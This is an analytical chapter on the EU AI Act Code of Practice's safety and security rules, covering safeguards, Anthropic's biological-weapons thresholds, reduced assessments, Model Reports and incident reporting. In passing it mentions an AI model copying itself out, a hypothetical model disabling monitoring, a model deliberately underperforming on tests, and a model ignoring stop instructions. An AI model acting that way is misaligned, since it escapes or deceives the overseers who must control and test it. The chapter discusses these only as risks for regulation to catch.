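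Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, which change what the model does or who can use it. Companies can remove dangerous material from the training data, filter requests and answers, train the model to refuse, or open access in stages. These measures must be robust enough to withstand people who try to defeat them, given how the company releases the model. A filter on a company's servers may be adequate for a chatbot, but it has no effect on a model that people run on their own machines.

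Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two of these measures used together. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

Companies can also loosen a safeguard after release. In August 2026 Anthropic adjusted Claude Fable 5's filters to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they had caught too much harmless work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5 still refused to help with work that could also be used to make weapons, such as virology and toxicology. The chapter's recitals encourage this kind of precision, and give the example of reducing biological risks without unduly reducing a model's value for medicine.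 But a signatory whose original case for release depended on the broader filter would need to reassess the risk before making such a change.

Commitment 6 covers **security mitigations**, which protect the model from theft and unauthorised access. A thief who copied the model's parameters could run it without any filter, so good safety measures are worth little without good security. The company has to set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it must be able to keep out. These include at least:

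- outside groups about as strong as ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company;
- insiders, who may be employees, spies or an AI model that tries to copy itself out.

The company must add any other attackers it expects, which would probably include foreign states if the model is very capable. An appendix lists the protections, such as encrypting the parameters and limiting who can access them. The company may replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective, and it may phase the protections in as the model becomes more capable.

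Suppose the company with the 51% result adds a filter. The new round of assessment starts with identifying risks, because a safeguard can change how an attack would happen. Criminals who can no longer ask for a complete attack program might request it in ten harmless-looking pieces, so the company needs a scenario and a test for that. If the filter stops nearly all such attempts, the company can probably justify a general release. If skilled testers get past it 40% of the time, the company could improve the filter or offer the model only to vetted customers, and then assess the risk again.

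### Anthropic's two biological-weapons thresholds

Anthropic's decisions in autumn 2026 show how one signatory makes this judgement. In December 2025 the company published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it described as a tiered system for judging model capabilities. It also has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic says it uses the framework to comply with the Code, and defines two thresholds that appear in both the framework and the policy.

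A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

Anthropic admits that it is difficult to say "with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, the lower threshold. Mythos 5.1's test results were mixed. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. On a virology quiz with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. But on a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening by DNA synthesis companies, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens.

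Anthropic was unsure whether the threshold had been reached, so it assumed that it had and applied the corresponding safeguards. This has the same effect as a safety margin, but without a calculation. The safeguards include real-time filters, payments to people who find flaws, and protection against theft. With them in place, Anthropic considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but "still not negligible", and it went ahead. Another company or a regulator could have made a different judgement about what risk is acceptable.

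Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, the higher threshold, although the model did very well on the automated tests for it. In one test, the model had to predict how RNA sequences would perform and design better ones, and it beat at least three-quarters of the 57 people who had taken the same test. In another, it used its knowledge of biology to predict which altered virus shells would assemble, and it outperformed a specialised protein model.

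The company considers these tests necessary but not sufficient, and it gave more weight to what experts saw when they worked with the model. Biologists gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for its help, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. They found that it had few new ideas, misjudged plans and made mistakes only a specialist would notice.

In a less reassuring exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect crops from an invented engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the other three, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. CB-2 depends on whether AI can replace scarce expertise, and in this exercise AI nearly did. The exercise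 is limited evidence about weapons because the task was defensive and there were only five teams.

Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Opus 5.5 on 22 September, finding that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. It gave both models the extra biological safeguards it had introduced with the previous generation, even though neither had reached CB-2. Applying safeguards before a model reaches a threshold leaves some room for error in assessing its capabilities.

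In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card, which reports graders' estimate that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports that teams had written with Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic did not say what kind of higher number would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

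This matters because the Code requires a signatory's tiers to be measurable. The chapter does not define "measurable", and expert ratings are a form of measurement, but they make a tier measurable only if the company has decided which rating would put a model in it. Anthropic's published benchmarks for CB-2 mark "notable capability", and a model can pass them without reaching the threshold. Anthropic could fix this without relying on automated tests, for instance by counting CB-2 as reached once half of its expert reviewers give a model the top score.

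Anthropic has also changed the wording of its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated version. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a site that tracks companies' policies, the older version focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The newer one is met only if a model can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification.

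On a plain reading, though, replacing an expert is harder than helping a team that already has experts. This difference could affect a provider's decisions. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If the threshold had depended on significant help rather than substitution, it would have been much harder to conclude that the model had not reached it.

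### Should there be a common level of acceptable risk?

The main objection to Commitment 4 is that each company decides for itself how much risk the public should bear. Two signatories could test identical models and both estimate a 1% yearly chance of an attack that causes over €1 billion in damage. If one accepts up to 2% and the other up to 0.5%, the first will release its model and the second won't. The second company then loses customers, and the public still faces the risk from the first company's model.

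The final text of Measure 4.1 requires a company to define measurable tiers of capability and explain how it uses them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. A company can define the tiers precisely and still be vague about how it uses them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) overstates the measure when it summarises it as a duty to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk".

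Separate limits for each company also don't account for the companies' combined risk. If ten companies each accept a 1% yearly chance that their model will cause a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^10, or almost 10% a year. Measure 4.1 requires each company to consider the overall risk from its own model, but nobody has to add up the risk across companies.

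The argument against a common limit is that it would be meaningless until people agree on how to measure the risk. In the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, the two sets of estimates for how much AI increased the risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. With differences that large, a company facing a legal limit of 1% could choose a method that gave 0.3% when another would have given 3%. The chapter's recitals acknowledge that finding the most effective methods for ensuring safety "remains an evolving challenge".

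Common capability tiers would avoid the need to estimate probabilities, but they could go out of date quickly. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test described above because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. It also reports that models are now too capable for its most concrete tests of AI research ability. If the drafters had written a score on such a test into the Code in July 2025, signatories might now have to apply a threshold based on a test that no longer measures anything useful.

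This is a good argument against a single number, but it doesn't justify having no common standard. The Code could have described the outcomes every signatory must treat as catastrophic, such as an attack that kills more than a thousand people, and required each company to state the highest probability it would accept. The estimates would still be rough, but the AI Office and the companies could see where their limits differed. Under the precautionary principle, which the chapter endorses, poor data is a reason for more caution and doesn't justify leaving the limit to the company that profits from the release.

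The AI Office can do some of this without changing the Code. It can compare the tiers in signatories' Frameworks, question the most permissive ones and issue guidance. The four specified risks are the obvious place to start because every signatory must already have tiers for them.

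## When may a provider do a reduced assessment?

A signatory may skip some of the chapter's requirements for a model that is no riskier than one already accepted. Appendix 2 calls the accepted model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". This mainly removes the need for outside testers, but the signatory must still assess the model itself. Small and mid-sized companies get some separate relief. A model less capable than one that anyone can download is exempt from the security commitment.

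One practical reason to allow reduced assessments is that many releases are cheaper or slightly altered versions of existing models. If a company released ten of these a year, and outside evaluators spent 20 business days on each of the four specified risks for every release, they would need 800 business days a year. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that giving outsiders more access could also strain the companies' own staff.

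### What counts as a safe reference model

Samwald and colleagues set three conditions, all of which the reference model must meet:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The company has "sufficient visibility" into its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards.
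- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

Models from before July 2025 can serve as reference models without ever having passed the chapter's assessment. The *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*, published by the chapter's drafters on a Future of Life Institute website, lists OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 among the most advanced models then on the EU market, so both are old enough to qualify. Without this rule, companies would have had no reference models when the Code began. But it means that an older model can count as "safe" because nobody has good reason to think otherwise.

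An older model's safety may also depend on its safeguards. METR notes that Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as if it might have reached the company's threshold for biological risk, and applied safeguards to match. A new model with the same abilities but weaker filters would not be similarly safe.

The chapter assumes that a signatory has sufficient visibility into its own models. It assumes the same for another company's model only if the signatory has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. Most competitors' closed models don't meet this condition. A downloadable model may not meet it either, because its developer may have published the parameters without enough detail about the training or safeguards. A signatory can try to show sufficient visibility in some other way, but it must then add a wider safety margin for what it doesn't know.

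### What the new model must show

A company compares the new model with the reference separately for each systemic risk. A model might qualify for cyber offence but not for harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must establish that:

- after identifying the model's risks, it foresees no materially different scenario from those for the reference;
- the model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error;
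- it knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The company may disregard a minor increase in capability if it doesn't materially increase the risk.

These benchmarks must follow the quality rules in Appendix 3, so a low score from a careless test is not enough. The lighter evaluations that a provider runs during development do not have to follow those rules.

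The comparison is also between single versions of each model. If a company offers one version with a web browser and another without, it can't assume that both qualify just because one does.

### Two candidates compared

Suppose a company wants to use an earlier model as its reference for cyber offence. It runs two benchmarks of 500 tasks each on the reference and on two new models, A and B.

| Benchmark | Reference | Candidate A | Candidate B |
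|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | 62% | 61% | 63% |
| Writing code to exploit flaws | 41% | 41% | 47% |

Candidate A meets the condition on scores, because neither of its scores is higher than the reference's. If the company foresees no new scenario and knows of no other difference that matters, A qualifies for cyber offence. If A could operate a web browser and the reference couldn't, A might not qualify despite its scores.

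Candidate B probably doesn't qualify. Its extra point on the first benchmark is small enough to ignore, but its 6 extra points on the second are not. A lower score on another benchmark would not offset this, because the condition applies to each benchmark separately.

The chapter allows only a negligible margin of error, and 6 points is not negligible. The difference could still be due to chance, since two equally able models can differ by about 6 points on 500 tasks at 95% confidence. But the company must also add a safety margin for measurement error, so this uncertainty should count against the exemption. Otherwise a company could qualify more easily by using a smaller, less precise benchmark.

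The company could instead argue that the increase is minor and doesn't materially raise the risk. B solved 30 more exploit tasks than the reference. The argument might succeed if public hacking tools could already solve all 30, but it would be very hard to defend if several involved the software that controls power stations.

The safety margin also complicates A's case. An equal score meets the condition on scores, but with 500 tasks, A's true score could be several points higher than the reference's. The chapter doesn't explain how to reconcile the two rules. The company could reduce the problem by using more tasks, since the same statistical allowance falls to about 2 points with 5,000.

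### What the company can skip

A model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer earns four reliefs:

| Requirement | When the company can skip it |
|---|---|
| Tests by independent external evaluators before release | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Free access for external evaluators after release | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Routine six-monthly updates to the Model Report | Only if the model qualifies for every systemic risk on the company's list |
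| Publication of summaries | For a Model Report, if the model qualifies; for the Framework, only if all the company's models qualify |

The rule on publishing a Model Report summary doesn't specify whether the model must qualify for one risk or for all of them. Requiring it to qualify for all of them makes more sense because a summary covers the whole model. Otherwise a company could withhold its results on biological weapons because its model was no better than an older one at manipulation.

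All other obligations still apply. The company must identify the risks, write scenarios, run its own tests, model and estimate each risk, and decide whether it is acceptable. It must maintain its safeguards, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must also send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the choice of reference model and explains how the new model meets each condition. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval before using the reliefs.

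METR's template interprets Appendix 2 more generously, allowing a company to use lighter-touch evaluations to confirm that a qualifying model remains within established bounds, and to simplify its reporting. The text gives this interpretation some support, because Appendix 2 refers to "reduced" as well as "exempted" parts of the assessment, and the recitals call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. But none of the four reliefs covers the company's own tests, so a signatory that replaced those tests with a quick check would be relying on a general principle despite a specific requirement.

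### When the reference loses its status

A reference model can stop being safe. Suppose a company relies on a reference model for cyber offence when assessing candidate A, and on 1 March 2028 it learns that criminals can reliably defeat the reference model's safeguards. If this gives reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, the company has until 1 September to find another suitable reference model or complete all the assessment work it skipped for A, including the external tests.

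The six-month deadline applies only to the skipped requirements. Six months is enough time to find evaluators and run the tests, but could be far too long to leave a dangerous model unchanged. Candidate A resembles the reference model, so it may have the same weakness. If that weakness makes A's own risks unacceptable, the company must act under Measure 4.2.

A serious incident involving the reference model can also require an update to A's Model Report, because the chapter's glossary defines "similar models" to include safe reference models.

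### Can small increases add up?

The chapter doesn't state directly whether a model that qualified as similarly safe can serve as the reference for the next one. If it could, a series of minor increases might produce a much more capable model that no outsider had tested.

Suppose each new model scores 2 points higher than the last on the exploit benchmark, and the company treats every increase as minor. Starting from 41%, the third new model would score 47%, the same as candidate B, which failed when the company compared it directly with the reference. The tenth would score 61%.

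The better reading of Appendix 2 prevents this. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. A provider that loses its reference model must complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment. The full assessment therefore includes the external tests, and a model that skipped them hasn't completed it. The provider must compare each new model with one that completed every part, or with one released before July 2025, and the total increase since that earlier model must be minor.

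A company could object that it did everything the chapter required, since the exemption is one of the rules for the assessment. The wording allows this argument, but signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which an unlimited series of untested increases would defeat. The AI Office could resolve the doubt with brief guidance.

A company can make a newer model the baseline by giving it a full assessment, including external tests. The external testers then examine all the increases since the previous baseline together, so changing the baseline does not let the company avoid outside review of them.

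### Can light-weight benchmarks reveal a new danger?

Benchmarks use fixed tasks, so they are unlikely to reveal a danger their designers didn't think of. METR also warns that benchmark scores don't map clearly to a model's capacity for real-world harm, so equal scores are limited evidence that two models are equally risky.

Benchmark scores are particularly uninformative near the top of the scale. Two models could each solve 98 of 100 hacking tasks even if one is far better at harder attacks. A company that relied on such a test would probably breach the requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks, but deciding when a benchmark has become too easy takes judgement.

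A benchmark of abilities would also not measure differences in behaviour. Two models could have identical hacking scores while one ignores instructions to stop much more often, which would matter greatly for loss of control.

Besides benchmark results, the company must consider new scenarios and differences in behaviour, and its own tests must still include open-ended exploration. These protections help, but they depend on the company noticing the problem, since the comparison covers only "known" differences. A company that overlooks a new danger will conclude that its model qualifies, and can then skip the outside tests that might have found the danger.

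*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* argues that giving outside evaluators fuller access makes their tests more rigorous and reduces "false negatives", in which a dangerous ability goes undetected. A provider that skips external tests gives up that benefit. This may be reasonable for a cheaper version of a well-tested model, but it is harder to justify for a model with a new design or training method, even if its scores match the well-tested model's. A short open-ended test by outsiders would be a sensible compromise, since it costs much less than a full external evaluation and might still find something the company missed.

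### Reliefs for small and mid-sized companies

The chapter also makes allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and "small mid-cap enterprises" (SMCs), which have outgrown the SME limits. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* added definitions of both terms to the AI Act. The chapter uses the Act's definitions, so they now apply to signatories too.

According to the Council of the European Union, the European Commission defines an SMC as a company with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. These limits are three times the SME limits of 250 employees, €50 million and €43 million. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains in its recitals that SMCs face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs, and that support should not end abruptly when a company grows.

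The reliefs are modest:

- **Model Reports** can be less detailed, to the extent that the company's size and capacity make this necessary.
- **Responsibility for risk** can follow a simpler arrangement. One board member can oversee systemic risk instead of a committee, and the board can review the process periodically instead of relying on an internal audit department.
- **External evaluation** remains a requirement, both before and after release, but the company can ask the AI Office for help. The office "may" provide support or resources, so the company can't count on getting them.

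The recitals add that smaller companies may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but none of the commitments exempts them completely. A small signatory must still produce a Model Report and report serious incidents by the usual deadlines.

Few companies of this size can afford to train a model above the compute threshold, but some could. A start-up with 200 employees, €20 million in turnover and €2 billion from investors could count as an SME, because it has to meet only one of the two financial limits. If a large company controlled it, the rules on linked enterprises could take it over the limits. The start-up's model could be as dangerous as one from a much larger company, so it matters that the reliefs don't change the standard for acceptable risk. With that much money, it would also struggle to argue that it lacked the capacity to write a detailed report.

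### The security exemption for weaker models

Commitment 6, on security, doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model. Unlike the reduced requirements for similarly safe models, this exemption covers the whole commitment and doesn't depend on a reference model's safety.

The chapter gives no method for comparing models with different strengths. Suppose a company's model scores 55% on hacking and 40% on biology. One downloadable model scores 60% and 35%, and another scores 50% and 45%. Each beats the company's model in only one field. The exemption requires at least one model with superior capabilities, so the company shouldn't be able to combine the strengths of two. A model with equal capabilities would not be enough either, because the company's model must be "inferior".

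As downloadable models improve, more closed models will become exempt from the security measures. This makes sense for theft, but less for sabotage, which the measures are also meant to prevent. If an employee secretly altered a model that thousands of businesses used, a stronger downloadable model would not protect those businesses.

The AI Act has no equivalent to the Code's exemption. Article 55 of the Act still requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk, so an exempt signatory would be unwise to leave its model unprotected.

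## What must providers report, and what does the public see?

A signatory must give the AI Office a detailed Model Report on each model, and a first report on any serious incident within 2 to 15 days. The public gets much less, because signatories must publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish safety reports on their major models anyway, but they largely choose what to include.

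### The contents of the Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the chapter divide the report into five parts.

| Part | What the company must provide |
|---|---|
| 7.1 Description and behaviour | How it built the model, how people use it, which versions exist and how it intends the model to behave |
| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, what would defeat that argument and how it made the decision |
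| 7.3 Evidence | Risk estimates, test results, safeguards and their limitations, security, and development plans for the next six months |
| 7.4 External reports | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, and its reasons for choosing an evaluator or having none |
| 7.5 Wider risk landscape | Anything about the model that materially changes systemic risk more broadly |

The company must specify how it intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, which instructions take priority and which topics it should refuse. It must also provide the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The AI Office can then compare the model's behaviour with the company's own standard. For example, if the specification for the invented model Alder forbade it to disable monitoring and a test showed it doing so, nobody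 would need to argue about whether that was acceptable.

The description of use must cover any role the model has in developing, overseeing or testing other models. If Alder had graded its successor's safety tests, a flaw in Alder could have distorted those results.

The evidence must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have brought out the model's full abilities. If the difference is large, the company's case depends heavily on its safeguards.

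The random samples from each test help the AI Office interpret the results for itself. Five samples should reveal a fault that affects every run, such as a broken tool, but could easily miss a rarer one. If a model deliberately underperformed in 5% of runs, five samples would have only a 23% chance of including such a run, while 60 samples would have a 95% chance. The office's right to ask for more samples is therefore important. The company must also hand over any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, even if that run was not in the random sample.

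Outside evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and including their reports doesn't imply that the company agrees with them. A company may also arrange for evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had, which should make it easier for an evaluator to complain if either was inadequate.

The last part covers discoveries that could also affect other models. Samwald and colleagues give examples such as a much more efficient model design, or written reasoning that people find harder to read. Another example is an easier way to spread training across many sites, which could let developers train large models without one huge data centre.

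### Why the reasons for proceeding matter most

Measure 7.2 requires the company to argue that it was safe to release the model. The other parts of the report mostly supply evidence for that argument, and a company could submit hundreds of pages of accurate test results without making it. The company must update the report when something materially undermines the argument.

The company therefore has to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. The chapter doesn't specify how precise these must be. Alder's developer could write them in either of these ways:

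| Vague condition | Condition that others can check |
|---|---|
| Alder becomes much better at hacking | Alder solves more than 45% of the hacking tasks |
| The filters become less effective | Skilled testers get past the filters in more than 5% of attempts |
| Criminals start to misuse Alder | Investigators link Alder to an attack on critical infrastructure |

If the conditions for repeating the assessment are vague, the company could decide after each event that they hadn't been met. It has a reason to prefer vague conditions, since precise ones could force it to do the assessment again. The AI Office should object to vague conditions when it first receives the report, before anyone knows which side will benefit from the wording.

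The company must also describe how it made the decision, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced it. If an evaluator had advised against release, the company would have to explain its own decision even if it attached the evaluator's report.

### What the AI Office and the public receive

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The full text, without redactions | A summary, if necessary |
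| Model Report | The full text, except where national security law requires redactions | A summary of the results and safeguards, if necessary |
| Detailed technical records | On request | Nothing required |
| Serious incident reports | Yes, and national authorities where applicable | Nothing required |

The national security exception covers any national security law that binds the signatory, so it could include American law. This might matter for nuclear risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. An American company might therefore have test results that it could not legally show to the AI Office.

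The technical records include detailed descriptions of the model's design, tests and safeguards. The company must keep them for at least ten years after the model's release. It doesn't have to compile its records of key risk decisions in one place until the AI Office asks.

Measure 10.2 requires a provider to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The provider can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The measure sets no deadline and doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so the provider makes the first judgement.

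The measure's text better fits a broad reading, under which publication is usually necessary because outside researchers can find mistakes and companies that build on the model need to understand its risks. The measure specifically exempts similarly safe or safer models from publication, and that exemption would have little purpose if providers rarely had to publish anyway. On a narrower reading, publication is rarely necessary because the AI Office already has the full documents.

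### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), a short post dated 31 July, describes how the company's practices support the Code. It lists testing before release, public system cards, testing by outside experts, and the Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI shapes its models' behaviour. The post doesn't go through the chapter's measures or give test results. It refers readers to the *Frontier Governance Framework* for how OpenAI's practices align with the Code.

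OpenAI (2026) had published that framework in May. It is about 20 pages long and is both the public summary of OpenAI's Framework under the Code and the company's framework under California law. It defines three capability tiers for each of cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. For example, a model reaches the second CBRN tier if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 could.

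The summary is detailed enough for an outsider to compare it with the chapter, and some differences stand out.

| What the chapter requires | What OpenAI's summary contains |
|---|---|
| Measurable tiers for harmful manipulation | No tiers; OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" |
| An estimate of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | No estimate |
| A justified set of trigger points for lighter-touch evaluations | Two possible trigger points, with no justification |
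| A six-monthly update for the most capable models, unless their capabilities, propensities and affordances are unchanged, or another exception applies | A six-monthly decision on whether to update, with an exception if capabilities have not "materially" changed |

These differences don't prove a breach, because the chapter's requirements apply to the full Framework, which the public can't see and which may contain the estimate and the justifications. The gap on manipulation is harder to explain this way, since OpenAI writes that it is still in the early stages of developing a way to assess that risk. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true, but the chapter requires both monitoring and measurable tiers for this risk.

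OpenAI documents its assessments of individual models in Model Reports and publishes details in system cards or other reports at launch. A reader can't tell what a system card leaves out without seeing the corresponding Model Report.

### Should outsiders see more?

Just before the Code appeared, a coalition of civil society groups and academics asked for more public transparency, especially about companies' risk management documents. The coalition argued that this would be fully in line with the AI Act, according to MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code for AI* (2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that several members of the European Parliament later accused the Commission of allowing public transparency provisions to be removed at the last minute.

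They worry that a summary can be accurate and still hide the judgement that matters most. In the earlier safety-margin example, the way the company combined two allowances for error determined whether its model was in Tier 1 or Tier 2. The company could write in its summary that the model was "below Tier 2, after a safety margin". That would count as a high-level description of the result, but readers couldn't tell from it that the conclusion depended on a questionable calculation.

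There are good reasons to keep parts of these documents confidential. Biological test questions or a list of a filter's weaknesses could help an attacker. The Model Report must also describe the company's development plans for the next six months, which competitors would want to see. Companies might write less candidly about their doubts if they expected to publish every word. The chapter therefore places the documents under Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule.

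But these reasons only justify removing details from a summary, which Measure 10.2 already allows, not withholding the summary or omitting its main argument. Without helping attackers or competitors, a company could usually publish its reasons for proceeding, the size of its safety margin and most of the conditions that would invalidate its argument.

Partnership on AI, which took part in drafting the Code, says in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that future versions should give more detail on when companies should release summaries and what those summaries should contain. The AI Office could provide much of this detail through guidance.

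A company can also promise more than the Code requires. A company following METR's template would publish summaries without first deciding whether they were necessary, except for similarly safe or safer models. It would also announce when a model became capable of sabotaging critical safety work inside the company, even if it had not released the model. METR notes that a Framework doesn't have to discuss public transparency.

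### Reporting serious incidents

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Commitment 9 sets a deadline for the first report on each kind of harm.

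| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

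The reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the event. The company must report even without proof if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The chapter allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances. It states these deadlines in "days" but others in "business days", so weekends presumably count.

The five-day category goes beyond the Act's list of harms, which doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. If thieves copied a model's parameters but had not yet harmed anyone, a company might argue that no serious incident had occurred. That argument is weak for a signatory, since the chapter names this kind of theft, but a non-signatory could make it more easily. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't settle the question because, as the law firm Freshfields points out, it covers only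 high-risk AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty.

Suppose that on 3 May 2028 hackers destroy equipment at a power company. On 8 May, Alder's developer finds records suggesting that the hackers used Alder to write the attack program. The developer must send a first report by 10 May, covering the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, Alder's role and the developer's response. It should also recommend any action the authorities ought to take. If the developer doesn't yet know something, it must say so.

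The next report is due by 7 June, and further ones at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident. Resolving it means repairing the harm where possible, and assessing and reducing the related systemic risks. If the company does this by 1 July, its final report is due by 30 August. That report must explain the root cause, including what the attackers typed, what Alder produced and how any safeguards failed.

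Such an investigation is possible only if the company kept the right records beforehand. According to the chapter's recitals, the relevant information is often scattered, and companies may have lost or overwritten it by the time they learn of an incident. Signatories must therefore have a process for tracking incidents, look for them in sources such as police and media reports, and tell users and other companies how to report them. They must keep incident records for at least five years.

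Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In November 2025, the Commission published a form for these reports, with fields that follow Commitment 9. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the form is meant to help providers show compliance with Article 55 of the AI Act. Providers that haven't signed the Code have the same legal duty, so the form is a good indication of what the AI Office expects from them too.

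### How incidents change the assessment

Signatories must take serious incidents into account when they estimate risk. Before the attack, Alder's developer might have thought there was an 80% chance that the yearly risk of such an attack was 1%, and a 20% chance that it was 10%. Its average estimate would have been 2.8%. An attack within the first year makes the higher figure much more likely:

(0.2 × 0.10) ÷ (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 71%

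The average estimate rises to about 7.4%. If the company had set its limit at 5%, it could no longer consider the risk acceptable. It might also need a new risk scenario if the hackers had used Alder in a way the company had not foreseen.

Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, also count as evidence when a company identifies risks, but they have no reporting deadline of their own. If the power company had stopped the hackers in time, Alder's developer might never have had to file an incident report, even though the attempt would have revealed the same weakness in its safeguards. The AI Office might have learned of the weakness only from an updated Model Report, or from the report on a later, successful attack.

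A provider may also need to do a new assessment after an incident involving a competitor's similar model, but the competitor reports incidents to the AI Office and doesn't have to publish the reports. Other companies may know only what appears in the news. The AI Office can warn them, but confidentiality rules limit what it can share. A brief public notice of each serious incident, without the technical details, would let every provider check whether its own model had the same weakness.

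## How was the chapter drafted, and what did lobbying change?

Nine independent experts wrote the chapter between October 2024 and July 2025, and about 1,000 participants could comment on their drafts. AI companies won several changes that the experts openly credited to them, including looser publication rules and less frequent reviews, though the final text partly reversed the change to reviews. The companies did not get rid of outside testing, which became harder to avoid after the second draft. One of the most disputed changes, the removal of discrimination from the list of mandatory risks, has no documented link to company lobbying.

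### Who wrote the text and who could comment

The AI Office set up four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance, and their work became the Safety and Security chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the one on governance. Each of these groups also had two vice-chairs. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests.

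These nine people drafted the text, and the AI Office gave them legal advice and organisational support. They did not adopt everything it suggested. The list of systemic risks stayed in the Code, even though the AI Office wrote in a note in the second draft that the list might fit better in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for companies that don't sign the Code.

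The early rounds were rushed. The Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). The third came out on 11 March 2025, about a month late. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, four weeks over Christmas for the second and less than three weeks for the third. They sent 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second.

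The chairs then had only three weeks to turn the first set of responses into a new draft. They warned readers that passages left unchanged were not necessarily final, since the chairs might not have got to them yet. The last round took more than three months, from the final deadline for comments to the finished text of 10 July, and the Commission published no draft in between.

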